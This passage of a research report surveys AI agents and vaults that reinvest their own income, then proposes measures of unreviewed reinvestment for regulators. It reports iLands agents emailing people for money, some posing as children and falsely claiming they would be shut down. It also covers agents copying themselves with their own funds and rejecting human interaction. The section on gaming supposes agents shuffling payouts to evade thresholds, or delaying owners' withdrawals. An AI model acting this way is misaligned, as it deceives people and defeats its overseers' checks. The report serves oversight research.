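Much of the software that reinvests money outside the laboratory may involve no AI. It runs in crypto vaults, blockchain programs that pool people's deposits and invest them by written rules. Agents meant to fund their own operation from their earnings are newer and hold much less money.

### Vaults that reinvest their own income

Chainscore Labs describes a vault as using two contracts, which are programs that the blockchain runs. One takes deposits and pays withdrawals, and the other invests the money. A bot called a keeper or harvester regularly triggers the second contract to collect its earnings.

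Suppose a lending vault holds $1 million, divided into a million shares. Each week, borrowers' interest and other rewards come to 0.15% of the pool, or $1,500 in the first week. A bot has the rewards converted into the currency that people deposited, which the vault then lends out again. Nobody receives new shares, so each share is worth $1.0015 after the first week and about $1.08 after a year.

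The vault reinvests everything it earns, whether its depositors are saving for old age or withdrawing money every month, so depositors who want a payout have to redeem shares. Someone with 10,000 shares must redeem about 750 of them to take out the first year's income. If depositors have the inertia that Madrian and Shea found in pension savers, many will leave the money in the vault.

Depositors can usually redeem their shares at any time, but a vault can pay out only money that it has not lent. ASPERN's *What autonomous capital is actually doing*, which tracks vaults through public blockchain records, found that vaults held $11.34 billion in October 2026, of which they had not lent out $1.90 billion. Some of the rest was in trading vaults, but if many depositors tried to withdraw at once, some would probably have to wait. Sentora's *AI Agents, Verifiable Curation, and the Future of Modular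 DeFi* lists a 2025 "Withdrawal Trap" among past failures.

ASPERN has established how 434 vaults, which hold nearly all the money, are controlled. A single key controls 55 of them, holding $1.47 billion, with no guardian (a second party who can block changes). A person or company presumably holds most of these keys, so the main dangers are theft and loss rather than an agent with goals of its own.

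### How much of this money AI agents manage

ASPERN sorts the vaults by their signs of automation.

| Vaults | Number | Money held |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trading observed, but nothing declared | 330 | $4.60 billion |
| Declared as software-run, or on a platform built for software | 2,189 | $1.11 million |
| All others | 1,267 | $6.74 billion |

The $4.60 billion is held in vaults that appear to be automated, which are not necessarily managed by AI agents. According to ASPERN's *Methodology*, the site infers automation from the platform a vault uses, its name and the timing of its trades. A vault looks automated if it trades evenly through the day and night, faster and more regularly than a person could, with many trades falling exactly on the hour or minute. These signs distinguish software from people, but they cannot show whether the software is an AI agent that chooses investments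 or a short script that sells rewards every hour.

Operators rarely say which AI model they use. According to ASPERN's *Agent-managed vaults*, no operator of the 632 vaults that the site tracked in August 2026 named one. The list shows "Claude Opus" beside one $11.3 million vault, but ASPERN marks that declaration as a demo. The vaults in the second row of the table hold an average of about $500 each.

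The count also can't show a trend yet. In August, ASPERN's *The independent record of which machines can actually manage money* found evidence of machine management for 1.1% of $3.85 billion, or about $42 million. Two months later, the figure for automated vaults was more than a hundred times higher. Better measurement probably explains most of the increase, because by then ASPERN was reading six times as many vaults, and it can identify more of them as it observes more of their trading.

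Some vaults have grown very quickly. One on the August list had returned about 77,000% in under two years, despite at one point falling 99.8% from its peak. It held only $466,000. ASPERN cannot yet determine how many other strategies an operator tried and abandoned, so the surviving vaults make automated investing look better than it is.

Large vaults would also struggle to keep such returns. When ASPERN estimates how much capital a strategy could absorb, it assumes that no strategy can account for more than 10% of a market's daily trading. Many vaults also make similar bets. In October, 26 vaults held positions in the cryptocurrency Monero, with 99% of the money on the same side, so a single price move could hurt nearly all of them on the same day.

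### Agents that pay for their own computing

On the platform iLands, people create agents with names and personalities. Each agent has a balance of credits, called tokens, that falls whenever it writes a reply or makes a picture. The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a comment that Smith (2026) reposted in September. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest" and can recover once it has tokens again.

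At that time, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, but the others were not necessarily earning enough to cover their costs. At the average rate of spending, the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days, and Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reported 77,508 active agents by 23 October. Nearly two-thirds must have joined after Tang's comment, and many could still have been spending their starting balance.

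Some agents have earned money from outsiders. iLands mentions one that received $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, a railway tunnel in Massachusetts, and another that won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online. The average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, so $25 would cover more than three months. But for all 77,508 agents to cover their costs with $25 jobs, people would have to buy about 700 of them every day.

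Demand seems to be far below that. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes one agent's email with the subject "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them asking for money in some form. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that agents also emailed Futurism's newsroom to ask for $20, and that some pretended to be children. The agents said they would be shut down without the money, but according to Tang, an agent without money is only suspended.

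*I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) contains one agent's account of its finances. The agent first ran on gifts, then on income from work it found within the platform, and then on outside money when Bronsdon paid for the essay. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) notes that these agents work to pay for their own tokens rather than to make money for their creators. Most of their income therefore covers running costs and doesn't count as reinvestment.

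### Automaton and its copies

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program from early 2026 that closely resembles the design in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. On its first run, it creates its own Ethereum wallet and starts work on a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It can rent servers, register web addresses and pay for AI models with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. It can also edit most of its own code.

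What it spends depends on its balance.

| Tier | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the best models and all its tools |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little computing as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

The tiers help an agent survive but not accumulate money. Suppose computing costs $5 a day in the normal tier and $2 in the one below, and the agent earns $3 a day in either. It loses $2 a day until it drops a tier, then gains $1 a day until it moves back up. It could repeat this cycle for years without building a surplus. If the agent also earned less with the cheaper model, it might never recover.

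A successful automaton can start a copy on a new server, put money in the copy's wallet and write its genesis prompt. Suppose an agent earns $6 a day, spends $5 and needs $50 to start a copy. It can afford one after 50 days. If every copy does equally well, there will be 128 agents after 350 days. But if each agent earns only $4 a day, copying makes it run out of money sooner. An agent with $100 could run for 100 days alone. If it gives half to a copy that does no better, both stop after 50 days.

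No money returns to the creator in either case. Automaton has three built-in laws: it must never harm anyone, must earn its living honestly and must not deceive people. None of them requires it to pay its creator. The creator may inspect every change Automaton makes to itself, and the README lists commands for checking its status, reading its logs and adding funds, but none for taking money out. A creator who runs the program on their own computer could presumably copy the wallet's key to withdraw money, but that is not a built-in payout.

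The README gives no figures for automatons' earnings. In a February 2026 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026), the founder said that thousands of automatons were contacting the code-hosting site GitHub. That shows people were running the program, but not that any copy was covering its costs. Bankless wrote the same month that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's computing service worked at a meaningful scale. It also reported an objection from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who warned against agents that lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. There seems to be no public count of automatons that have covered their costs without help.

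Similar projects offer little evidence. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped because their deposit ran out or their user ended them. One ran for 653 cycles and had just added a subscription form when it stopped. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats an account of a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five failed and one was still running. The account is second-hand and appears on a marketing site, and even if it is accurate, the success rate would be very uncertain with only six agents.

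EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* makes the clearest claim of automatic reinvestment. It describes the company's own product, a cartoon-drawing agent called Sovra, as "reinvesting revenue without human intervention". Verifying this would require knowing who paid Sovra, how much its computing cost and whether EigenCloud covered any of the bills.

### The rise and fall of Spore.fun's agents

Spore.fun put a stricter version of this idea into practice. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which provides computing for crypto projects, launched it in December 2024. The agents ran and kept their wallet keys in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look inside.

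In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months. They examined its blockchain records and 17,232 posts by the original agent, and interviewed two of the project's developers. Each agent began by issuing a memecoin, a token that people buy mostly as a joke or a bet, and promoting it on the social network X. Money from the token paid for the agent's computing.

If an agent's tokens reached a total market value of $500,000, the program created a copy of the agent with small random changes, for example to how often it posted. The copy then issued its own token. An agent that missed the target within a set time, for example 14 days, had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common treasury.

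| Generation | Agents created | Per agent in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

By May 2025, the original agent was still running, but all 13 descendants were gone. It had $114,072 in its wallet, and its token had a market value of $1.1 million. It had probably covered its costs, but the money came from speculation on its token rather than from customers buying a service.

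Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced the agents' chances more than any trait in their original design. The first two children, Adam and Eve, attracted speculators almost as soon as their tokens went on sale. Trading bots known as snipers bought up the first supply of new tokens before ordinary buyers could, and wiped out an early generation. The developers responded by changing how the agents launched tokens, first by spreading the money over seven candidate tokens and later by abandoning any launch that looked suspicious.

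Adam and Eve had identical code, but they diverged after two weeks of different conversations on X. Adam posted that its offspring should have no "human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed human ideas for their design. Tong then wrote different rules for the two families. Eve's descendants would set aside fixed portions of their money for trading, running costs and a share of profits for their parent. Neither family survived, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that pays out some of its money does worse than one that keeps it all.

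The rules for copying made popularity more important than wealth. An agent with almost no money could reproduce if speculators valued its token at $500,000, while an agent with $400,000 in its wallet and an unpopular token would have had to shut down. A larger balance helped only because it paid for more time to attract buyers.

People also kept some control over the agents despite the sealed hardware. The developers could end any agent with a switch, and X could cut an agent off from its buyers by suspending its account. X also limited each account to 2,400 posts a day.

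### Where the income comes from

Truth Terminal had already shown how profitable attention could be. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey began it as performance art and let it run its own account on X, where it asked for money and secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong report that its associated memecoin, GOAT, peaked at a valuation of $1 billion in 2024. That figure is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, not the value of Truth Terminal's holdings, and nobody could have sold all the tokens at that price.

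Income from speculation is a poor basis for compounding. An agent that sells memecoins earns money only while new buyers keep coming, whereas a vault that lends money earns interest as long as its borrowers pay. The agent can invest the proceeds in a more productive business, but then its growth depends on that business.

Payments that look like sales also need checking. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a proposed internet standard, cites measurements of agent payments over 280 days. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, and another 64% moved money between linked accounts. Only the remaining 15% could have come from independent customers and been real income for an agent's operator.

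ASPERN's total for trade among agents is also small, at about $1.0 million by October 2026. The site had found 572,437 addresses that had paid an agent, but could identify only 1,080 of them as agents. The rest could belong to people, companies, agents that ASPERN cannot identify, or operators paying themselves.

### Who owns the money in law

None of these agents can legally own money, because only people and legal entities such as companies can own property, and an AI system is neither. A private key lets an agent control a wallet but doesn't make it the legal owner. If an automaton earned $1,000, a court would probably look for the person or company that set it up.

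Responsibility is harder to assign when agents create other agents. Hu and Rong ask who should answer for the economic harm that an agent's children or grandchildren cause. The candidates include the original developers and the people who chose to trade with the agents. Hu and Rong suggest that holding the agent itself responsible seems legally and practically unworkable.

Vaults raise a different legal question because depositors have a claim on money that somebody else may control. Veda argues that "vault" describes a technology, not a legal category, and would first ask where investors still have to trust a third party with legal authority over their assets. The operator of a vault whose rules nobody can change has much less authority than the operator of one controlled by a single key.

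An agent can manage money that belongs to a company or a trust. A trust's trustee must be a person or a company, but the trustee can leave the investment decisions to the agent.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could own property with no human members. Its founder would sign an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Many American states make this difficult because they dissolve a limited liability company that has had no members for 90 days.

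Some American lawmakers want to explicitly prohibit AI systems from owning property. A 2024 Utah law already prevents state bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or running companies. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, filed for the 2026 session, would also deny them personhood.

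Such laws make it harder for an agent to do ordinary business, since it cannot enforce a contract or recover stolen money in its own name. They would not take a key away from an agent that already has one, and they would change little for an agent that works through a person's or company's account.

### How much money, and what spreads

The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in buildings, machines and other fixed assets. All the money in the vaults that ASPERN reads equals a little over three hours of that investment, and the $1.11 million in vaults openly run by software equals about one second. These comparisons overstate the vaults' relative size, because they set money built up over years against the rate of new investment. They also leave out agents that trade in ordinary brokerage accounts, but the capital that agents now visibly reinvest is far too small to affect anybody's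 share of the economy.

The way these systems spread matters more for the argument than their present size.

| System | Main source of money | What makes it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Vaults | Deposits, interest and trading profits | People deposit more |
| iLands | Company support, gifts and small jobs | People create more agents |
| Automaton | Whatever its creator adds and it can earn | An agent with enough money funds a copy |
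| Spore.fun | Speculation on memecoins | A token reaches a set market value |

In three of the four cases, growth depends mostly on attracting people. A vault with good returns grows by reinvesting them, as in the models of market selection, but it can grow much faster by attracting new depositors. A vault with $1 million that earns 8% gains $80,000 in a year, and a single large deposit could add more than that immediately. Depositors can also reverse this growth by withdrawing their money.

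An agent can attract people without serving them. The iLands agents that pretended to be children were trying to attract money, and Spore.fun's rules rewarded popular tokens whether or not their buyers profited. In Lo and Zhao's model, human rewards favour helpful agents only when people can tell which agents have helped them, but memecoin buyers have little besides the price to judge by.

Automaton comes closest to selecting for agents that accumulate money, because an agent with a surplus can fund copies of itself without anyone's approval. This could matter a great deal if agents learned to earn reliably. For now, even an automaton that has started dozens of copies might only be passing on money that its creator put in.

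## Reinvestment rates and retained earnings as early signals

Shares of wealth change slowly, so they would give a late warning that people were losing influence over capital. Reinvestment rates can change much faster. Suppose agents manage 1% of all capital, earn 8% a year and pay out half of it, while all other capital grows 4% a year. The agents' share stays at 1%. If they stop paying out, their reinvestment rate jumps from 50% to 100% in the first year, but their share of capital rises only to 1.04% that year and takes nearly 19 years to reach 2%.

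The reinvestment rate gives early warning only if it changes, and it may not. An agent told to grow a business reinvests everything from its first day, and Holdeen's trusts kept nearly all their income from the start. In such cases, observers have to check whether payouts begin when an owner would want the money.

### What AI does and who gets the income

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) already combines some related public data on AI investment, companies' adoption of AI, robots, computing's energy use, and changes in employment.

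Such figures indicate how much AI systems do, not how much influence people have lost. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone uses AI to write code, people may still decide what the code is for.

Reinvestment data would also show where the income goes. For example, two shops that agents run without supervision might each have sales of $50,000 a year and a profit of $800, but one sends the profit to its owner and the other spends it on extra stock. They contribute equally to AI's share of GDP, and their unsupervised spending differs by less than 2%, so only their payouts, $800 and nothing, clearly distinguish them.

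Payouts would also help interpret what *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) calls "ghost GDP", which is positive when output grows faster than labour income. During rapid automation, GDP, productivity and company earnings could all rise while the part of the economy that depends on consumers shrinks. If people receive the missing wages as income from capital, they can still spend the money. If agents reinvest it, the gap between output and labour income looks the same, but people have less to spend.

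### Four candidate measures

The last column applies each formula to two other shops. Each has $10,000 of capital and earns $800 in a year. One owner takes out $400 and spends four hours reviewing the shop and its agent's instructions. The other takes out nothing and hasn't looked at the shop for two years.

| Measure | Formula | The two shops together |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment rate | (net income − payouts) / net income | 75% |
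| Payouts to people | payouts that reach people in a year / assets | 2% |
| Capital per hour of review | assets / hours of owner review in a year | $5,000 |
| Unreviewed reinvestment | reinvestment under instructions nobody has reviewed for a year / all reinvestment | 67% |

A review here means that a person looks at what the agent has done and then confirms or changes its instructions. Logging in to see the account balance doesn't count. The formulas don't use a company's retained earnings balance, because a large one usually belongs to an old company that pays regular dividends.

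Banks and brokers already record the payments needed to calculate the reinvestment rate, and tax authorities know what companies earn and distribute. The main thing missing is a label for accounts that agents run, which some brokers could easily add. According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from customers' accounts since June 2026, within limits the customer sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants. Brokers can presumably distinguish orders that arrive through these connections from orders customers place themselves.

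Elsewhere, it is much harder to tell whether an agent manages the capital. An agent that logs in to a bank's website through a browser looks like the customer. ASPERN identifies no registry of agent-run vaults and finds operators' declarations unreliable, because they can claim an agent where there is none or fail to disclose one.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute with the Bank of England, counts publicly available programs that give agents new tools. The number that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The study counts tools, not payments, and leaves out tools that companies keep private. Stein suggests that financial regulators could track agents' share of all transactions. If they did, they could also ask how much of the money went to people.

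The reinvestment rate is also undefined for an agent with no net income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* counts an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. An agent can meet that definition by breaking even, with no net income, and most agents running businesses today lose money.

**Payouts to people** can be calculated even in a year without income, and price gains don't distort them as much, but the calculation requires knowing who received the money. Tax authorities are best placed to collect this data because they can match a company's payments to people's tax returns. Public blockchain records are a poor substitute. ASPERN warns that a vault that moves money to a centralised exchange looks the same in those records as a vault that spent it, and one trading platform shows ASPERN no more than 100 depositors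 per vault.

Even a correctly recorded payout can mislead. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three ways for a developer to arrange the wallets of an agent and its copies:

- If every copy keeps its own earnings, the developer receives nothing and has no control over the money.
- If all copies share one wallet with the developer, there may be no payouts for years, yet the developer can withdraw everything at any time.
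- If each copy sends part of its surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer, payouts continue even after the developer has died.

The shared wallet would cause a false alarm, and the payments to a dead developer would hide a true case. A better measure would count money only when a person spends or moves it, but few institutions could observe that.

Platforms that run agents could collect data on **capital per hour of review** from their logs. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. Users chose settings and wrote a strategy, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. The platform called its agents 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes for each agent. A user who spent a minute reviewing each call would have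 needed about 36 hours, so users of such a platform can realistically review only the strategy and a sample of trades.

A log can record when somebody changed a strategy, but not how long they thought about it or whether they understood it. Average capital per hour of review also hides the accounts that matter most, those nobody reviews. The two shops together average $5,000 per hour of review, although nobody has reviewed one of them, which holds half the capital. That shop's own ratio is undefined because it had no hours of review.

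**Unreviewed reinvestment** avoids division by zero and requires only the date of the last review. American law on unclaimed property offers a precedent. When an owner has had no contact with an account for long enough, the institution holding it must hand the money to the state, which keeps it for the owner to claim. The tax firm Ryan explains that under the uniform act of 2016, a recurring transfer set up by the owner counts as activity, but automatic reinvestment of interest or dividends doesn't.

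Some states, including Florida, ignore recurring transfers as well as automatic reinvestment when deciding whether shares are unclaimed. NAUPA's *The Power of Positive Legislation*, a presentation by state officials and consultants, argues that recurring transfers often don't show whether the owner is aware of the account, since the owner may be dead. Florida presumes that shares are unclaimed three years after the owner last acted on the account or communicated about it.

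Institutions that follow Florida's rule already need to know when each owner last acted, but they would have to record separately whether the owner reviewed the agent's instructions. In many other states, the dormancy period starts only when a letter to the owner comes back undelivered. NAUPA points out that an account with only electronic communications can escape this rule indefinitely. Private companies and cryptocurrency wallets may have no outside institution to record a review.

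### A pension and a treasury

The reinvestment rate is weak evidence on its own because very different accounts can have the same rate. For example, a pension account and a small company's treasury might each start with $1 million, earn 8% a year and reinvest all of it. After ten years, each would hold about $2.16 million. The pension belongs to a 45-year-old who plans to retire at 65. The small company's only shareholder died without telling anyone about the company, and the agent managing its treasury is still following an instruction to grow the money.

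| | Pension account | Treasury with no active owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment rate | 100% | 100% |
| Payouts to people | 0% | 0% |
| Owner review | One hour a year | None |
| Unreviewed reinvestment | 0% | 100% |
| Who can withdraw the money | The saver, subject to pension rules | Nobody who knows about it |
| When payouts should begin | At 65 | No date |

If the saver stops reading the yearly statement, the accounts become identical on all four measures. They still differ in the last two rows, which can't be filled in from income or asset figures. Unclaimed-property law handles this problem by using the date when payouts should begin. In Tennessee, the three-year dormancy period for a retirement account can't start until tax law requires withdrawals, so a 45-year-old who ignores a pension doesn't trigger it. The owner of an agent-managed account could likewise set a date after which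 a lack of payouts would count as a warning.

### A hypothetical screen

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 agent-managed accounts. In 2% of them, nobody is paying attention any more or is likely to start. All 200 of these reinvest nearly everything, but so do 60% of the other 9,800, whose owners are simply saving. A search for high reinvestment would flag 6,080 accounts, and only about 3% of those would be unattended, compared with about 2% of accounts picked at random.

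The regulator then drops every flagged account that somebody has reviewed within the past year. That leaves 90% of the true cases and 10% of the flagged ordinary accounts. Finally, it writes to the owners of the remaining accounts and asks them to confirm their instructions. We assume that the owners of 95% of the remaining true cases and 20% of the remaining ordinary accounts do not answer.

| Accounts left on the list | True cases | Ordinary accounts | Share that are true cases |
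|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Reinvest nearly everything | 200 | 5,880 | 3% |
| Also had no review in a year | 180 | 588 | 23% |
| Also did not answer the letter | 171 | 118 | 59% |

The result depends mostly on the question about review and little on the reinvestment rate. Screening for high reinvestment misses none of the true cases, but the review step misses 20 and the letter another nine.

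These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many accounts have escaped attention. If only 0.2% had, about 3% of the accounts with both high reinvestment and no review would be true cases. If 10% had, the share would be 63%. Nobody knows what percentage of agent-managed accounts have escaped attention.

Officials should base their response to a flagged account on these odds. A list on which 77% of the entries are false alarms is good enough for sending letters, since a letter takes an ordinary saver only a few minutes to deal with, but it is far too unreliable for freezing accounts. Officials should also start with the largest accounts, because one neglected treasury of $500 million holds as much as 50,000 shops with $10,000 each.

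### Cases the measures would miss

An agent can lower its reinvestment rate without paying any money to people. If the treasury's agent pays all its income to a second company that another agent manages, the treasury's reinvestment rate falls from 100% to zero, and it appears to be distributing everything it earns. A regulator would have to combine the two companies' accounts to find that they still reinvest everything. Each additional company makes this harder, especially if it is in another country.

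A more serious gap is that the reinvestment rate misses spending on influence. Suppose a treasury with an owner earns $80,000 a year. Its agent spends $40,000 on lobbying and political advertising, records it as a business expense, and pays the remaining $40,000 to the owner. The treasury's net income is $40,000 and its reinvestment rate is zero, although half of the $80,000 went towards gaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's influence as well as their income, so a regulator would need to see political spending reported separately. An unusual rise in running costs compared with similar businesses would also be worth asking about.

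Some systems may not appear in the data. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payments. If its ownership records were lost, it could keep running as before, and a regulator who started from a list of owners would not find it.

Fagan also discusses people who hide their ownership. They could take profits through anonymous payments and evade tax, which would let an apparently ownerless business charge less than its competitors. The business would appear to make no payouts even though a person controlled it, so it would add to the false alarms about loss of human influence.

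### Gaming a measure once it matters

A measure may stop predicting well once regulators act on it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) expects advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold. If the rule flagged accounts that reinvest more than 95% of their income, an agent could pay out 6% in December and arrange for the money to return in January. A regulator could catch this particular trick by subtracting new deposits from payouts over several years.

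*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends measures that change over time and are hidden from the people and agents in the market, much as companies don't know exactly what an auditor will check. But honest owners have good reason to want to know which rules apply to them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and audit accounts at random. If auditors examined a random 5% of accounts each year, an agent that shuffled its payouts for 30 years would have a 79% chance of being audited at least once.

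Reviews are even easier to fake than payouts, and this can happen without any agent intending to deceive. A platform that wants to save its customers trouble could send each of them a yearly message with a "Continue" button. The measured rate of unreviewed reinvestment would then fall to almost zero, even though hardly any customers had read anything.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for this by sending overseers examples they should flag. For example, a broker could add a fake $500 payment to an unknown company to the list of payments an owner approves. An owner who reads carefully enough to catch 80% of such payments has less than a 1% chance of missing three in a row, while one who approves everything will always miss them. A reply to the post notes that these tests mostly catch the failures testers expect. The tests also miss institutions that notice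 a problem but respond slowly, or avoid responding because they fear liability.

### Patterns over time

Payouts that respond to what happens in owners' lives are better evidence than the level of reinvestment in any one year.

| Event | If the owner is saving by choice | If people have lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner retires or loses a job | Payouts usually start or increase | Payouts stay at zero |
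| The account earns much less than similar investments | The owner moves some money or changes the instructions | Nothing changes |
| The owner dies | An executor takes over | The agent continues on the old instructions |
| Someone with the right to the money asks for a large sum | The money arrives | The agent delays, or finds a new need for the cash |

One account may go unchanged for a harmless reason, such as a retired owner having plenty of other income, but a trend across many accounts is harder to explain that way. A worrying trend would start with rarer reviews, followed by a rise in unreviewed reinvestment, and then payouts that no longer respond to events that used to trigger them.

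Suppose 60% of owners who retire in 2030 withdraw money from their agent-managed accounts within two years, but only 30% of those who retire in 2040 do. The later group might withdraw less because they have better pensions or want to leave more to their children. Researchers could check by comparing them with people of the same age and wealth who manage their own accounts. If 60% of those people still withdraw money, the agents are the more likely explanation. The reinvestment rate for all accounts might barely change over those ten years, because most owners would still be too young to retire.

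Even this pattern could arise either because the agents make withdrawals difficult or because retired owners have stopped thinking about the accounts. Asking some of the owners to withdraw a small sum would help distinguish these explanations, since an owner who has merely forgotten an account can still get the money.

### Testing the measures on past data

Researchers could test the measures before many agents hold money, using accounts that their owners lost track of. COST's *The Best and Worst of State Unclaimed Property Laws* (2013) reports that American states held more than $40 billion of unclaimed property. Some of it came from investment accounts, and brokers may still have records of those accounts' income, withdrawals and contact with the owner. Researchers could calculate the measures for the few years before each owner lost touch and compare them with those of similar accounts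 whose owners stayed in touch.

The hypothetical screen can be tested in the same way as a model of political crises. BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a model that uses news coverage to detect threats to political institutions, such as coups. The researchers fitted it to data from 1989 to 2014, then tested it on later months, up to October 2025. They measured the share of true events it caught at each rate of false alarms. In the hypothetical screen, high reinvestment alone catches all the true cases but also flags 60% of ordinary accounts. Requiring a lack of review as well reduces the share of true cases caught to 90% and the share of ordinary accounts flagged to 6%.

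Unclaimed property is a seriously flawed test of whether unreviewed reinvestment signals lost influence. A state lists an account as unclaimed because the owner has done nothing for years, and unreviewed reinvestment measures nearly the same inactivity. It would therefore predict the state's list very well even if it had nothing to do with lost influence.

The test therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on inactivity. One option is to match old brokerage records with death registers and look for accounts that kept reinvesting for years after the owner died because no heir knew about them. Another policy Fagan proposes could also produce such cases. It would give ownership of some untraceable AI systems to whoever first took control of them, with bounties where ownership alone wasn't worth the effort. Every successful claim would identify a system that had run without an owner.

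Researchers could use decades of published company accounts to test whether long periods without payouts predict that owners have lost control, or mostly identify companies that are growing. They could take companies that paid nothing out for ten years and compare those that later resumed payouts with those whose shareholders had to sue for the money or sell at a large discount.

The number of confirmed cases also limits how precisely a test can estimate a measure's success rate. If a measure catches 18 of 20 known cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 94%.

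Past cases also contain no agents that knew about the measures and adjusted to them, so a good result would be an upper limit on how well the measures work once regulators use them. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International. Brokers therefore already have a reason to keep detailed logs. If they also record when a person last reviewed each agent's instructions, which nobody will be able to reconstruct later, researchers could repeat the test on agent-managed accounts within a few years.
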